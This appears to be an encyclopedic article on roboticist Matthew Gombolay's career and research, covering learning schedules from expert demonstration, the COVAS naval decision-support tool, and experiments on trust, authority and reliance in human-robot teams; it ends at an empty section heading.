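# Matthew Gombolay: career and research from MIT and Lincoln Laboratory to Georgia Tech's CORE Robotics Lab

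## Education, posts and awards

Matthew Gombolay is a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta. He is an associate professor in the School of Interactive Computing and directs the Cognitive Optimization and Relational (CORE) Robotics Laboratory, which he founded. He trained in mechanical engineering and then in aerospace engineering, and his research has included work in a hospital's labour ward and on naval missile defence. Most of his research is about how a machine can learn what a skilled person knows and then work usefully beside that person.

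Gombolay's field is human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots work together, usually through experiments with human participants. Researchers need to run experiments with nurses, for example, to find out whether nurses will follow a robot's advice and whether they are right to. In an interview for Georgia Tech's *Faces of Research*, Gombolay called his own branch "algorithmic" human-robot interaction. He said he works out how to design robots that can interact intelligently with people towards a shared goal, such as building aeroplanes, preparing meals or playing table tennis.

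A robot needs a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A programmer can write the policy by hand if somebody can state the rule, but experts often cannot state theirs. Learning from demonstration avoids this problem by having a person do the task while the machine records what they choose in each situation. A learning algorithm then fits a policy that makes similar choices. The method also suits people who cannot program. *Developing Design Guidelines for Older Adults with Robot Learning from Demonstration*, which Gombolay wrote with Hedlund-Botti, Seelam and others, presents it as one way for older people to tell a robot at home what they want, since their needs differ and change over time.

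Gombolay first wanted machines to learn scheduling, which means deciding who does which task, when and with what resources, subject to deadlines and other limits. A resource nurse, who runs the logistics of a hospital ward, does this all day, matching patients to rooms and nurses to patients. The number of possible schedules grows very fast. Ten jobs on a single machine can run in 3,628,800 different orders, and every further choice, such as the worker, room or starting time, multiplies the count. In his doctoral thesis, *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2017), Gombolay wrote that researchers had rarely applied learning from demonstration to scheduling because of this growth, which leaves too many states for a learner that has to represent every one.

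### Johns Hopkins and MIT

Gombolay received a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering from Johns Hopkins University in 2011, according to his entry in Georgia Tech's College of Computing directory. Early that year, the Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had offered him a place and told him that Professor Julie Shah would like him to join her laboratory. Gombolay recalled that the laboratory was then a room full of old turbomachinery, and he had to trust that the robots would come.

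Shah's laboratory, the Interactive Robotics Group, develops robots and planning software for work in teams with people. Gombolay stayed for five and a half years. The group often relied on undergraduates, who built simulations, wrote control code and in one case ran a whole experiment with human participants. Gombolay used robots including the PR2, a two-armed research robot on wheels, and the NAO, a small humanoid. He told Georgia Tech for a November 2018 profile that his interest in the human side of automation came partly from a flying lesson.

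MIT awarded him a master's degree (S.M.) in aeronautics and astronautics in 2013. He submitted his doctoral thesis in the Autonomous Systems programme on 11 January 2017, and the degree is dated February 2017.

Shah supervised the thesis. The other committee members were Andrea Thomaz, Bilge Mutlu, Hamsa Balakrishnan and Peter Szolovits, with Laura Hiatt and Sung-Hyun Son as readers. According to Gombolay's acknowledgements, Thomaz and Mutlu were among the first professors he met in human-robot interaction. Thomaz steered him towards workable assumptions, and Mutlu pressed him to isolate the variables in his experiments and to think about how a human-robot team should interact. Balakrishnan's models of air traffic controllers' decisions persuaded him that a program could capture an expert's way of scheduling and improve on it. Szolovits knew the history of artificial intelligence in medicine,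 including which ideas others had already tried.

At Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the obstetrician Neel Shah taught Gombolay to do ward rounds and write clinical notes, much as he would a third-year medical student. Another physician there, Toni Golen, helped him get access to staff and information. Gombolay gave the most credit to the labour ward's nurses, who asked him almost every day where their robot was.

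The sponsors match this mixture of medicine, robotics and defence. Besides a fellowship from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's main funder of basic research outside medicine, the thesis names three:

- the CRICO Harvard Risk Management Foundation, part of the organisation that insures Harvard's affiliated hospitals against malpractice claims;
- Aldebaran Robotics, the French company that made the NAO;
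- the US Navy (PMR-51).

### Lincoln Laboratory

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, in Lexington, Massachusetts, is a research centre that MIT runs for the US Department of Defense. It builds and tests prototypes of military technology, and much of its work is classified. It is separate from MIT's campus departments and has its own professional staff.

Gombolay served as technical staff at Lincoln Laboratory between defending his dissertation and joining Georgia Tech, and adapted his research for the Navy, according to official biographies such as the one MIT (2025) printed for a robotics seminar. His work with the laboratory began earlier, in about the middle of 2015, when he had a year and a half of his doctorate left. In his thesis acknowledgements, dated January 2017, he wrote that Son had invited him to Lincoln Laboratory "one and a half years ago" to see what his scheduling method could do for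 the training of naval officers.

The difference matters for the origin of his ideas. Son gave him data from real naval operators, and one of the two real-world tests in the thesis is the defence of a ship against missiles. The Navy problem was therefore part of his doctoral research well before he finished it, and the staff post continued that work. Georgia Tech's aerospace engineering directory also lists an award that fits the earlier date, a Modeling and Simulation award for team training from the National Training and Simulation Association in December 2015.

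The staff post lasted from early 2017 to the summer of 2018. Its best-known product was COVAS, software that speeds up the search for the best schedule by learning from an expert. COVAS won an R&D 100 Award.

### Georgia Tech

Gombolay joined Georgia Tech's School of Interactive Computing as an assistant professor at the start of the autumn 2018 semester. The school is part of the College of Computing and covers the areas of computer science that deal most directly with people and the physical world, including robotics. He also holds an unpaid courtesy appointment in aerospace engineering.

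Georgia Tech's *Honoring Faculty Promotions, Spring 2024* (2024) lists Gombolay among those promoted to associate professor, with an asterisk marking new tenure, a permanent appointment. The university's *Celebrating Tenure* (2024), a page created on 7 May of that year, names him as one of 33 newly tenured faculty members. The aerospace directory still lists him as an assistant professor, but the latest prize it includes dates from March 2022, so the text is probably about that old. His College of Computing entry has "Professor (any rank)", a database category that doesn't indicate seniority.

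The new rank probably took effect in August 2024. Georgia Tech's *3 IC Faculty Members Awarded Promotions* (2019) gave 15 August as the effective date for that year's promotions in his school, once the Board of Regents, which governs Georgia's public universities, had approved them. The 2024 promotions may well have followed the same schedule.

As of late 2026, Gombolay remains an associate professor with tenure. A university profile still listed him as an associate professor in August 2026. Georgia Tech's *Honoring Faculty Promotions, Spring 2026* (2026) is easy to misread as announcing his promotion to full professor, because it includes a photograph of him with Aaron Young, a mechanical engineer, and their exoskeleton project. Its list of new full professors includes Young and three of Gombolay's colleagues in Interactive Computing, but not Gombolay.

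### Fellowships and awards

His honours are a mixture of research money and prizes, and the titles do not always make clear which is which.

In September 2011, as he began at MIT, Gombolay became a fellow of the NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship Program. The fellowship pays a student a stipend for three years and gives the university an allowance towards tuition. Because it is not tied to a professor's project, a new student has some freedom in choosing a subject. In August 2013, Gombolay received a prize for the best intelligent-systems paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, the professional society for aerospace engineers.

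In February 2018, while still at Lincoln Laboratory, Gombolay won first place in the National Fire Control Symposium's Early Career Award for his talk "Enabling Battle Management via Machine Learning Models of the Human Pilot". Fire control means directing weapons at their targets. The talk's title suggests the same approach as his thesis, with a pilot in place of the naval officer or the nurse. The award is open to speakers who entered the field within the previous seven years. According to the symposium's *NFCS Award Program*, potential impact counts for 35% of the score, technical or operational depth for 25%, presentation and the handling of questions for 25%, and relevance to fire control for 15%.

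In the same year, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, chose him as one of its Risers in a competition for early-career researchers held around the agency's sixtieth anniversary. According to Georgia Tech's *Research Scientist, Assistant Professor Represent IC in DARPA Risers Event* (2018), DARPA's programme managers picked 50 people based on short written proposals. A judged poster session reduced the 50 to ten, and five-minute talks reduced the ten to three, who presented their work at the anniversary event. Gombolay was among the 50, and Stefan Lee, a research scientist in the same school, reached the last three. Risers gained an audience with the agency's managers, who decide what DARPA funds.

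Georgia Tech also named him the Anne and Alan Taetle Early-career Assistant Professor in 2018. The post is for junior faculty and runs for a fixed term, and the university can offer it to a new recruit on top of the ordinary appointment. His term has ended, and Georgia Tech's *Endowed Chairs and Professorships* lists Teodora Baluta as the current holder.

Gombolay's biographies list a "NASA Early Career Fellowship", which was a research grant from NASA's Early Career Faculty scheme. The scheme is open to assistant professors without tenure and funds technology at an early stage of development. NASA announced nine winning proposals on 13 September 2019, according to the University of Rochester's *Professor Thomas Howard Awarded the NASA Early Career Faculty Award* (2019). In an earlier round, NASA offered up to $200,000 a year for up to three years.

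Gombolay's project was titled "Scaling the Power of the Astronaut via Workload-aware Robotic Apprenticeship and Explainable Autonomy". According to the summary in NASA's *Scaling the Power of the Astronaut via Workload-aware Robotic Apprenticeship*, rovers on Mars take a great deal of human labour. Operators monitor the rover's condition, analyse its sensor data and send it commands, sometimes steering it directly, even though a radio signal can take more than twenty minutes to arrive. Gombolay proposed methods for a robot to infer the goals and strategies of the people it works with and judge when to act more independently. Operators who hear from a rover only after such a delay have good reason to want its decisions explained. "Explainable" refers to explainable AI, systems whose decisions people can inspect directly or have explained to them.

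Georgia Tech gave Gombolay "Thank a Teacher" awards in four of the years from 2018 to 2022, and he won a student-recognition award for excellence in teaching in 2024.

Gombolay's largest award with a published sum is the NSF's CAREER grant of February 2024, which came about three months before Georgia Tech announced his tenure. CAREER is the foundation's most prestigious programme for early-career faculty, and is meant for those who can serve as role models in both research and education. Georgia Tech (2024) put the grant at nearly $600,000. The money is for collecting data on how older adults interact and communicate with assistive robots, and then writing algorithms that help such robots understand what their users need. The university expected the data set to be the largest of its kind.

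Gombolay argued for the project on social grounds. The number of older Americans is rising, and many have neither money for a home nurse nor adult children with time to spare. People "deserve to age with dignity and not just be locked away", he said. There is also a technical case for it, as Hedlund-Botti and colleagues observed that researchers had not evaluated learning from demonstration with older adults, who are among the people teachable home robots are supposed to help.

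## Learning to schedule by watching experts

Companies that want to automate their scheduling have usually hired consultants to interview the people who make the schedules by hand and turn their answers into rules. In a 2017 paper, Gombolay wrote that this approach fails because experts readily name the things they look at, such as deadlines and travel distances, but usually cannot explain how they use them to reach a decision. Questionnaires had not worked much better. An earlier program called PTIME surveyed office workers about how they liked to arrange their meetings, converted the answers into a mathematical objective and computed the best time for each new meeting. After the program had been in development for about ten years, users accepted only 60% of its suggestions.

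Exact optimisation doesn't need the expert's rule, but it becomes too slow as problems grow. Assigning and ordering tasks with deadlines and waiting times is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. According to the 2017 paper, the best exact methods for problems with complicated timing could handle at most five workers and 50 tasks. Gombolay also calculated that, in the worst case, planning a labour ward with ten nurses, 20 rooms and 20 patients minute by minute for 12 hours involves more than 2 to the power of a million combinations. A resource nurse makes these scheduling decisions every shift, and Gombolay wanted to capture the nurse's shortcuts in a program without asking the nurse to explain them.

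### Why not infer the expert's goals?

Inverse reinforcement learning was the most common way to learn from experts at the time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns a policy that earns as much reward as possible. The inverse version starts from the expert's actions, looks for a reward function that would make those actions the best choices, and then computes a policy to maximise that reward. Researchers had used this method for driving and helicopter aerobatics. Its appeal is that a program that has inferred the goal can, in principle, do better than the person who demonstrated the task.

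Gombolay thought inverse reinforcement learning was unsuitable for scheduling. The method models the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. The classic algorithm, which Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004, has to solve this process again for every new guess at the reward, and a large schedule has too many states for that. The algorithm also needs the transition probabilities or, in some variants, a simulator to practise in.

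Schedules are also difficult to model as Markov processes, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The next state of a schedule also depends on earlier events, such as when somebody started a job that another job must follow an hour later. A modeller can include that history in the state, but this makes the number of states even larger.

Gombolay therefore chose to learn the policy directly. Others had done this for simpler decisions. A model from Balakrishnan's work on air traffic controllers predicted which runways they would use, and in 1992 Claude Sammut and colleagues trained an autopilot on pilots' flights. The drawback is that a program trained to copy an expert's choices also copies the expert's mistakes.

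### From one decision to four training examples

The method is called apprenticeship scheduling. Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues presented it in *Apprenticeship scheduling* (2016) at an artificial intelligence conference in New York. Its central idea comes from web search, where an engine can score each page separately, compare pages two at a time, or rank the whole list at once. Gombolay compared tasks in pairs because a schedule shows only which task the expert chose at a given moment, not how the expert would have ranked the others.

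At each moment, the program describes every waiting task *i* with a list of numbers, its feature vector γᵢ. Another vector, ξ, describes the situation as a whole, for example the share of workers who are idle. When the expert chooses task *i*, the program makes two training examples for every task *j* that the expert passed over:

[ξ, γᵢ − γⱼ], with label 1

[ξ, γⱼ − γᵢ], with label 0

The program leaves ξ out of the subtraction because it is the same for every task and would cancel to zero.

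Suppose a repair worker has three jobs waiting. Job A is due in 10 minutes and is 40 metres away, job B is due in 30 minutes and is 20 metres away, and job C is due in 20 minutes and is 90 metres away. The worker goes to A. Leaving out ξ, that decision produces four examples:

| Comparison | Difference in deadline (minutes) | Difference in distance (metres) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | −20 | +20 | 1 |
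| A − C | −10 | −50 | 1 |
| B − A | +20 | −20 | 0 |
| C − A | +10 | +50 | 0 |

In general, a choice among *n* tasks gives 2(*n* − 1) examples, half with each label. No row compares B with C, because the worker's choice gives no information about that pair.

A standard classifier then learns to predict the label from the differences. Gombolay got his best results with a decision tree, which sorts examples through a series of yes-or-no questions. Here, asking whether the difference in deadline is below zero is enough to separate the 1s from the 0s, which no single cut-off on distance can do. From this decision alone, the tree would learn to choose the most urgent job. That could be wrong, because the worker may have cared about distance too, and the program would need data from more decisions to determine this.

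The trained classifier, f_priority(*i*, *j*), estimates the probability that the expert would take task *i* rather than task *j*. To choose a task, the program adds up each task's scores against all the others and takes the highest total:

*i*\* = argmaxᵢ Σⱼ f_priority(*i*, *j*)

If the worker's next three jobs are due in 15, 5 and 25 minutes, the urgency rule gives them 1, 2 and 0 points. The program picks the job due in 5 minutes.

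Experts sometimes schedule nothing even when tasks are waiting, so a second classifier, f_act, decides whether to start the winning task or wait. Its input is [ξ, γᵢ], the features of that task without any subtraction. Its training examples are labeled 1 if the expert scheduled the task at that moment and 0 if the expert scheduled nothing. At each time step, the complete program finds the task with the most points for each worker and schedules it if f_act returns 1. Otherwise the worker stays idle.

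Since f_priority compares only two tasks at a time, the program can learn from small schedules and then build larger ones. However, the classifier might rank A above B, B above C and C above A, and the task with the highest total in the voting might lose a direct comparison with another task. Gombolay pointed out both problems and suggested a remedy, but left measuring their effect to later work.

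### Tests on an artificial expert

Gombolay first tested the method on schedules made by a program instead of a human expert, so that he knew the right answer to every choice. The program scheduled 20 tasks for two workers on a 20-by-20 grid. If the workers moved slowly, it kept travel short. If equipment was the bottleneck, it gave priority to tasks that needed heavily shared equipment. Otherwise, it took the task with the earliest deadline. The method had to learn these rules and when each one applied.

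Trained on 85% of the data, a decision tree picked the right task at the right time in 95% of cases. It also recognised 96% of the moments when the mock expert scheduled nothing. Comparing pairs of tasks worked better than scoring tasks separately or giving the classifier every task's features at once.

The apprentice needed few demonstrations. In his introduction to the fullest account of the work, Gombolay reported up to 95% correct choices after 15 demonstrated schedules. He also tested the apprentice with a mock expert that chose a random task 20% of the time. After he tuned the size of the tree, the apprentice learned from 15 of these flawed schedules to average at least 90% accuracy, both in choosing tasks and in recognising when to wait. Five perfect schedules gave equally good results. With five flawed ones, the apprentice chose the right task 82% of the time.

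These are good results for so few examples, but the test suited the method. The features Gombolay gave the apprentice included the quantities in the mock expert's rules, and decision trees are particularly good at representing if-then rules. The errors were also random. Gombolay argued that this made the test harder, since a person who slips will more often pick the second-best task than a random one. That is reasonable for slips, but not for an expert's bad habits, which the apprentice cannot distinguish from rules.

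### The missile-defence game

To study real human decisions, Gombolay used the task of defending a ship against missiles. The crew can launch decoys that imitate the ship's heat or radar reflection and draw missiles away. Some decoys, such as drones, last for the whole engagement, while flares burn out. A decoy can divert several missiles, though it may take several decoys to divert a single missile. A decoy that draws one missile away can also send another into the ship.

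The data came from Strike Group Defender, a training game developed by Pipeworks Studio in Oregon. The game had five types of decoy and ten types of threat. Players gained 10,000 points for each threat they neutralised and lost 5,000 for each hit on the ship. They also lost between 25 and 1,000 points for each decoy they used. Scores changed slightly with the time missiles spent following a decoy or the ship. In all, 35 people played 311 games on 45 levels.

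On 16 of the levels, at least one player had kept every missile off the ship. Gombolay trained the apprentice on one successful game from each of 15 of these levels, tested it on the remaining level, and repeated this until all 16 had been tested. The apprentice averaged 87,540 points, 17% more than the human players' 74,728. It beat the players' average on 12 levels and fell short on four.

Gombolay reported this as significant at *p* < 0.011, which seems too strong. The probability of 12 or more heads in 16 tosses of a fair coin is 0.038, which still passes the usual threshold of 0.05 on a one-sided test, and 0.011 is the probability of 13 or more. The comparison also favoured the apprentice, because it learned only from successful games, while the human average included people who had let missiles through. The apprentice did better than the average player, but the test did not compare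 it with the best player on each level.

Gombolay describes the players as staff and contractors at a federally funded research centre, though other people sometimes call them naval officers or operators. MIT News' *MIT Lincoln Laboratory wins 10 R&D 100 Awards* (2018), for instance, says COVAS learned from "Naval officers". Some of the players had professional experience or training in missile defence, and others were only "generally knowledgeable" about it. People with different backgrounds may well follow different strategies, which makes it harder to learn one policy from all of them. Sammut's group had dealt with this problem by training a separate model for each pilot. The players were also at a screen, with no ship at risk, so the scores don't show how either the people or the program would do in combat.

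The choice of features matters as much as the choice of players. For each pairing of a decoy with a missile, the apprentice received indicators of whether the decoy would distract the missile, lure it into the ship or have no effect. Somebody therefore had to work out how the missiles would behave before the learning began. A diagram of the method in Reed Jensen's *Co-adaptive Human Machine Teaming with a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2019) shows that the outcomes of actions a person did not take come from a prediction model or a simulator. Gombolay had objected to inverse reinforcement learning partly because it needs a model of the environment. His method can learn without one, but in the naval problem its features relied on one.

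Gombolay relied on experts to name the features, and experts can leave something out. Staff on the labour ward accepted nearly 90% of the program's good suggestions, but the researchers learned only after testing had begun that one room had cardiac monitors and the others did not.

### COVAS: using the expert to speed up the search

A model trained to copy experts can produce a good schedule but cannot prove that it is optimal. COVAS (Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling) gives the model's schedule to a conventional optimiser as a starting point.

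The optimiser works on a mixed-integer linear program. This is a cost to minimise under linear constraints, with some variables that must be whole numbers, such as 1 if a particular decoy goes to a particular place and 0 if it doesn't. Branch-and-bound search fixes these variables one after another, so the possible schedules form a branching tree. Two bounds let the optimiser skip most of the tree:

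- **Upper bound:** any schedule that meets the constraints provides one, because the best schedule cannot cost more than one the optimiser already has.
- **Lower bound:** the optimiser drops the whole-number rule on a branch, so that it could deploy 0.4 of a decoy. This easier problem is quick to solve, and no real schedule on the branch can cost less than its answer.

Suppose the apprentice's schedule scores 100, where lower is better, and the lower bound on some branch is 104. No schedule on that branch can beat 100, so the optimiser discards the whole branch. If the best schedule so far had scored 160, the optimiser would have had to search the branch.

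To build the first schedule, COVAS simulates the new problem and takes the action the apprentice ranks highest at each step. It checks each action against some of the constraints, such as that a decoy must not steer a missile into the ship, and tries the next-best action if one fails. The commercial optimiser Gurobi then improves the schedule until the upper and lower bounds almost meet. An operator who can't wait can stop the search early, and the gap between the bounds limits how much better any other schedule could be.

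This arrangement works even with imperfect experts. A poor demonstration leads to a poor first schedule and a longer search, but the optimiser can still find the best schedule.

On the naval levels, COVAS found the optimal solution 6.7 times faster on average than Gurobi alone. It was 3.1 times faster at finding a solution better than the human expert's. Gombolay then trained it on a level with 10 missiles and tested it on new attacks with 10, 15 and 20. The average speed-ups were 4.6, 7.9 and 9.5 times, so the expert's help saved proportionally more time on the larger problems, where optimisation alone is slowest.

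The first schedule has to be reasonably good for COVAS to save time. Gombolay tested this by adding deliberate mistakes to the first schedules for a set of artificial problems, which gave 2,025 data points. Where travel was the main difficulty, COVAS still saved time with a first schedule 34% to 88% worse than the best one, depending on the kind of mistake. Where deadlines were the main difficulty, the margin was only 12% to 14%.

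"Optimal" here means optimal for the mathematical model, which assumes that each missile's response to each decoy is known. Gombolay listed uncertainty about missile behaviour as future work. The speed-ups are ratios, and Jensen plotted the computation times behind them on a scale that runs to 1,800 seconds, or half an hour. A search nine times faster could still take too long with missiles already in the air. The crew would then depend on the apprentice's first schedule or whatever improvement the optimiser had found by that point.

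### Lincoln Laboratory and the Navy

The plan for COVAS was at least as old as Gombolay's work with Lincoln Laboratory. His thesis proposal, dated 28 June 2015, was already titled *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling*. Sung-Hyun Son invited him to the laboratory at about that time, so Son probably contributed a hard problem and test data rather than the idea itself. *Decision Support Collaborators*, from Beaver Works, a centre that MIT and Lincoln Laboratory run together, lists Son among the laboratory's researchers in decision support. Son and Jensen, a member of the technical staff, co-authored the 2016 paper on apprenticeship scheduling and both later papers on COVAS.

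MIT Lincoln Laboratory had worked on the same naval problem before. Its booklet on prize-winning technologies, *R&D 100 Awards*, lists a 2015 award for the Self-Defense Distributed Engagement Coordinator, a tool that advises naval personnel on how to allocate their resources against anti-ship missiles. The booklet doesn't connect the tool to COVAS.

Jensen continued this line of research after Gombolay had moved to Georgia Tech. In November 2019 he presented a study in which people directed rescue workers in a simulated disaster while a program flew a drone alongside them. He planned to train an apprentice on a person's play, then use it as a stand-in for that person while optimising the drone's program. The first round, with about 25 people, used recordings of human play, with and without random changes, rather than the apprentice. Participants used fewer resources and reported a lower workload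 with a drone based on earlier human play, but the *p*-values were 0.042 and 0.057, and Jensen wanted more participants. A later round with more than 40 people included the apprentice, and Jensen was still analysing the results. He credited Gombolay and Rohan Paleja at Georgia Tech as collaborators.

COVAS won one of Lincoln Laboratory's ten R&D 100 Awards for 2018. *R&D Magazine* gives these awards each year to 100 inventions, which independent experts choose from hundreds of nominations. According to MIT News, the laboratory developed COVAS with the Office of Naval Research "to perform real-time ship defense".

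The accounts from MIT Lincoln Laboratory and MIT News establish that the Navy supported the work on COVAS and was its intended user, but not that a crew has relied on it at sea. Lincoln Laboratory describes the awards as being for technologies "transitioned during the year for use in real systems or applications", which could suggest that COVAS had gone into service. In its entry for COVAS, though, the laboratory mentions only real-time decision support based on what experts do, and names no ship, command or date. MIT News reported that emergency managers had tried another of that year's winners, a hurricane-evacuation platform, during three hurricanes in 2017 and that it became fully operational in 2018, but gave no such history for COVAS. If a crew has relied on COVAS at sea, Lincoln Laboratory might not be free to publish that.

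## Trust, authority and reliance between people and robots

Gombolay's interest in how readily people trust machines goes back to a mistake he made while learning to fly. In the lesson, which he described to Georgia Tech in 2018, his instructor told him to imagine that bad weather had closed his destination and to plan a diversion. He had to measure angles and distances on a map and work out the fuel while flying. She had him use the autopilot, so he entered an altitude and a heading and focused on the calculations. She then told him he had broken the first rule of flying, which is to aviate, navigate and communicate, in that order. The autopilot would have held its course towards a mountain or another plane, and it would not have warned him to turn back if fuel was low.

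"I can trust something, but that doesn't make it trustworthy," Gombolay said. Trust here means a person's willingness to be vulnerable to what a machine does. Trustworthiness is a property of the machine and depends on the task. His autopilot was trustworthy for holding a heading but not for avoiding mountains. Appropriate reliance is the behaviour of accepting a machine's advice when it is good and rejecting it when it is bad. Researchers measuring it have to include some bad advice so they can distinguish people with good judgement from people who accept everything.

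At MIT, Gombolay turned to human factors engineering, the design of machines around the people who use them. In his experiments there, he studied how much of a decision people should hand over to a robot and how doing so affects them.

### Who should assign the work?

The first experiment imitated a small assembly line. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (2014), Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues asked 24 people from around a university campus to build a Lego model from eight kits of parts. Each participant worked with a PR2 robot, which could only fetch kits, and with one of the researchers, who could fetch and build. The team had to fetch and inspect each kit before building it, and only one member at a time could use each of the two fetching stations.

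Each participant did the whole task three times, once under each condition, in an order that varied from person to person. Under manual control, the participant decided who would do each of the 16 fetching and building jobs. Under shared control, the participant chose only his or her own jobs and the robot assigned the rest. Under robot control, the robot assigned everything. A scheduling program called Tercio made the robot's assignments and set the order of the jobs in all three conditions.

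| Who assigned the jobs | Planning (seconds) | Assembly (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 | 582 |
| Participant and robot | 108 | 564 |
| Robot | 30 | 520 |

Planning accounted for more than four-fifths of the time that robot control saved over manual control. This somewhat overstates the program's advantage, since participants had to write out their assignments on a blank sheet of paper. But the robot's plans were also about a minute quicker to carry out.

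People did not rate shared control above robot control on any question, though Gombolay had expected them to like it best. They were more willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the jobs than if they shared the decision with it (*p* < 0.001) or made it alone (*p* < 0.01).

*Want a happy worker? Let robots take control*, an MIT News article, reported that workers preferred to have robots in control. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that people whom the researchers had told to keep the total time as short as possible preferred the arrangement that best served that goal. The participants were students and young professionals with no factory job at stake, and they spent 90 minutes with the robot. Because the robot's schedules were also the fastest, the experiment cannot show whether participants liked robot authority for its own sake. Testing a robot that scheduled badly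 would have separated the two explanations, but Gombolay did not do this. He told MIT News that machines should have more autonomy "if it helps people to work together more fluently".

Some participants disagreed with the majority. One wrote that there was "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". Another wanted to choose the tasks that were more fun, even if the work took longer, and a few suggested that the robot assign the work but let people override it. Gombolay and colleagues acknowledged that people who work with a robot every day for years might come to want different things, and proposed a longer study with manufacturing workers.

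Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) added all-human teams in a journal version of the study with the same title. Participants valued human teammates more than robots, but authority over the team's work raised a robot's standing more than a person's. People were also more likely to give themselves a disproportionate share of the work when a teammate was a robot. Tercio avoids that kind of imbalance by trying to minimize the heaviest individual workload.

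### The cost in awareness

Measuring speed and satisfaction doesn't show what happens when the robot fails and a person has to take over. That person needs situational awareness, an understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. In 1999, Mica Endsley and David Kaber found that more automation improved performance as long as it worked, but that people did much worse when it failed. Gombolay, Bair and colleagues studied situational awareness in teams like the one in the Lego experiment in *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors* (2017), noting that its loss in highly automated aircraft has contributed to hundreds of deaths.

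The researchers recruited 20 students, with an average age of 19.5, and assigned each to one of the three conditions. Everyone had three minutes to study the finished schedule. About 200 seconds into the work, the experimenter stopped the team without warning and asked what each member was doing, had done and would do next. The researchers scored the answers by counting the tasks that each participant wrongly named or left out.

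When the robot assigned the work, participants made an average of 2.13 errors about the team's current tasks, compared with 0.67 under shared control and 1.00 under manual control. Only the difference between robot and shared control was statistically significant. When participants were asked to list everything each member had done so far, they made an average of 7.88 errors under robot control and 3.38 under manual control. Shared control, at 6.67, did not differ significantly from either. People under robot control were also less confident that they knew what was going on.

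Each group had about seven people, so these averages are rough. The manual group also spent longer with the schedule, since they made it before reviewing it, which may explain part of their advantage. The direction of the result still agrees with Endsley and Kaber's findings in other settings.

In his advice to designers, Gombolay weighed this loss against the gains in speed and satisfaction. He recommended that a person keep the main authority if people will probably have to step in and reassign work, or if their mistakes would be serious. Otherwise, he thought the robot could have it. He considered shared decisions a suitable compromise for many applications, but his evidence for that is mixed. People under shared control made the fewest errors about what was currently happening, but they remembered the earlier work little better than people under robot control. In 2014, people had also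 liked sharing decisions less than leaving them all to the robot.

### Preferred work and enough of it

The same 2017 paper also contains two experiments on whether a robot should give people the jobs they like. In the first, 18 participants said whether they would rather fetch or build, and the robot then followed their preference, ignored it or went against it. They liked the robot best when it followed their preference and least when it went against it.

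Workload complicates this result, because people also had more to do when the robot went against their preferences. They worked for 448 seconds on average, compared with 373 when the robot followed their preferences and 345 when it ignored them. People with more work tended to have better opinions of the robot and the team. The correlation was positive on 16 of the 21 questions, but it was significant on only four, and weak even on those, at about 0.3.

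The second experiment, also with 18 people, separated the effects of workload and task preference. The researchers made four schedules of roughly equal length for each participant. Two contained only preferred jobs and two only jobs the person did not prefer, and within each pair one schedule kept the person about twice as busy as the other. According to the results table in Gombolay and colleagues' paper, being busier improved people's ratings on 12 questions and having preferred jobs improved them on ten, though the paper's text reverses the two figures. The researchers advised against giving people their favourite tasks if it leaves them idle. Gombolay added that workers with chronic fatigue might well want the idle time, and that an extremely heavy workload could be worse than a light one.

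Participants who were busy with preferred work also felt more strongly that the team had finished in the least possible time, even though all four schedules took about equally long. In the 2014 study, too, participants had judged the team's speed without being shown their times. They felt that the robot made the team efficient, and it did, but such feelings are a poor measure of efficiency. Idle time does not seem to explain the 2014 preferences, though, because Gombolay had checked and found no significant correlation between the two.

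### Good and bad advice on the labour ward

A robot can also give advice and leave the decision to a person. This is safe only if the person can recognise bad advice, and Gombolay tested whether staff at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center could. Neel Shah and Toni Golen co-wrote the resulting paper, *Robotic Assistance in Coordination of Patient Care* (Gombolay, Yang and colleagues, 2016). Shah told Johnson & Johnson that nurses who schedule a labour ward have "one of the hardest jobs in healthcare". People in comparably complex jobs in other industries have software to support their decisions, and he wanted to see whether artificial intelligence could do the same for his nurses.

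Nicole Seo, an undergraduate in Julie Shah's group, built a simulation of the ward from Gombolay's plans. He first used it to collect decisions from resource nurses to train the apprentice scheduler, and then to test the scheduler's advice. In the tests, nurses and doctors managed simulated patients while a NAO robot or an ordinary computer gave them advice, some of it deliberately bad, on which room and nurse to assign to a patient.

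The nurses and doctors accepted 90% of the system's good advice and rejected 90% of the bad. The rejection rate reflects their judgment, although MIT News' *Robot helps nurses schedule tasks on labor floor* took it as a sign that the system could tell good recommendations from bad ones. The two rates together are good evidence that the staff relied on the system appropriately, which the acceptance rate alone would not be.

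In his thesis, Gombolay reported that these experts trusted and relied on the humanoid robot more appropriately than on the computer, although a robot might have led people to accept bad advice more easily than a screen would. In *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care* (2018), he wrote that embodiment "appeared to benefit performance" after the quality of the advice changed during the experiment, when habits formed on the earlier advice were suddenly wrong.

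Participants still accepted one in ten pieces of bad advice, and advice that researchers have made bad on purpose may be easier to catch than a plausible mistake. A nurse quoted by MIT News thought the robot would be particularly useful to new nurses who did not yet understand the constraints of the role. But the 90% figures come from experts, and new nurses are the people least likely to notice when the robot is wrong.

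The team also ran what it called a pilot demonstration, in which the robot assisted resource nurses on the real labour floor. Julie Shah said the aim was not to develop robots that make decisions entirely on their own.

### Do explanations help?

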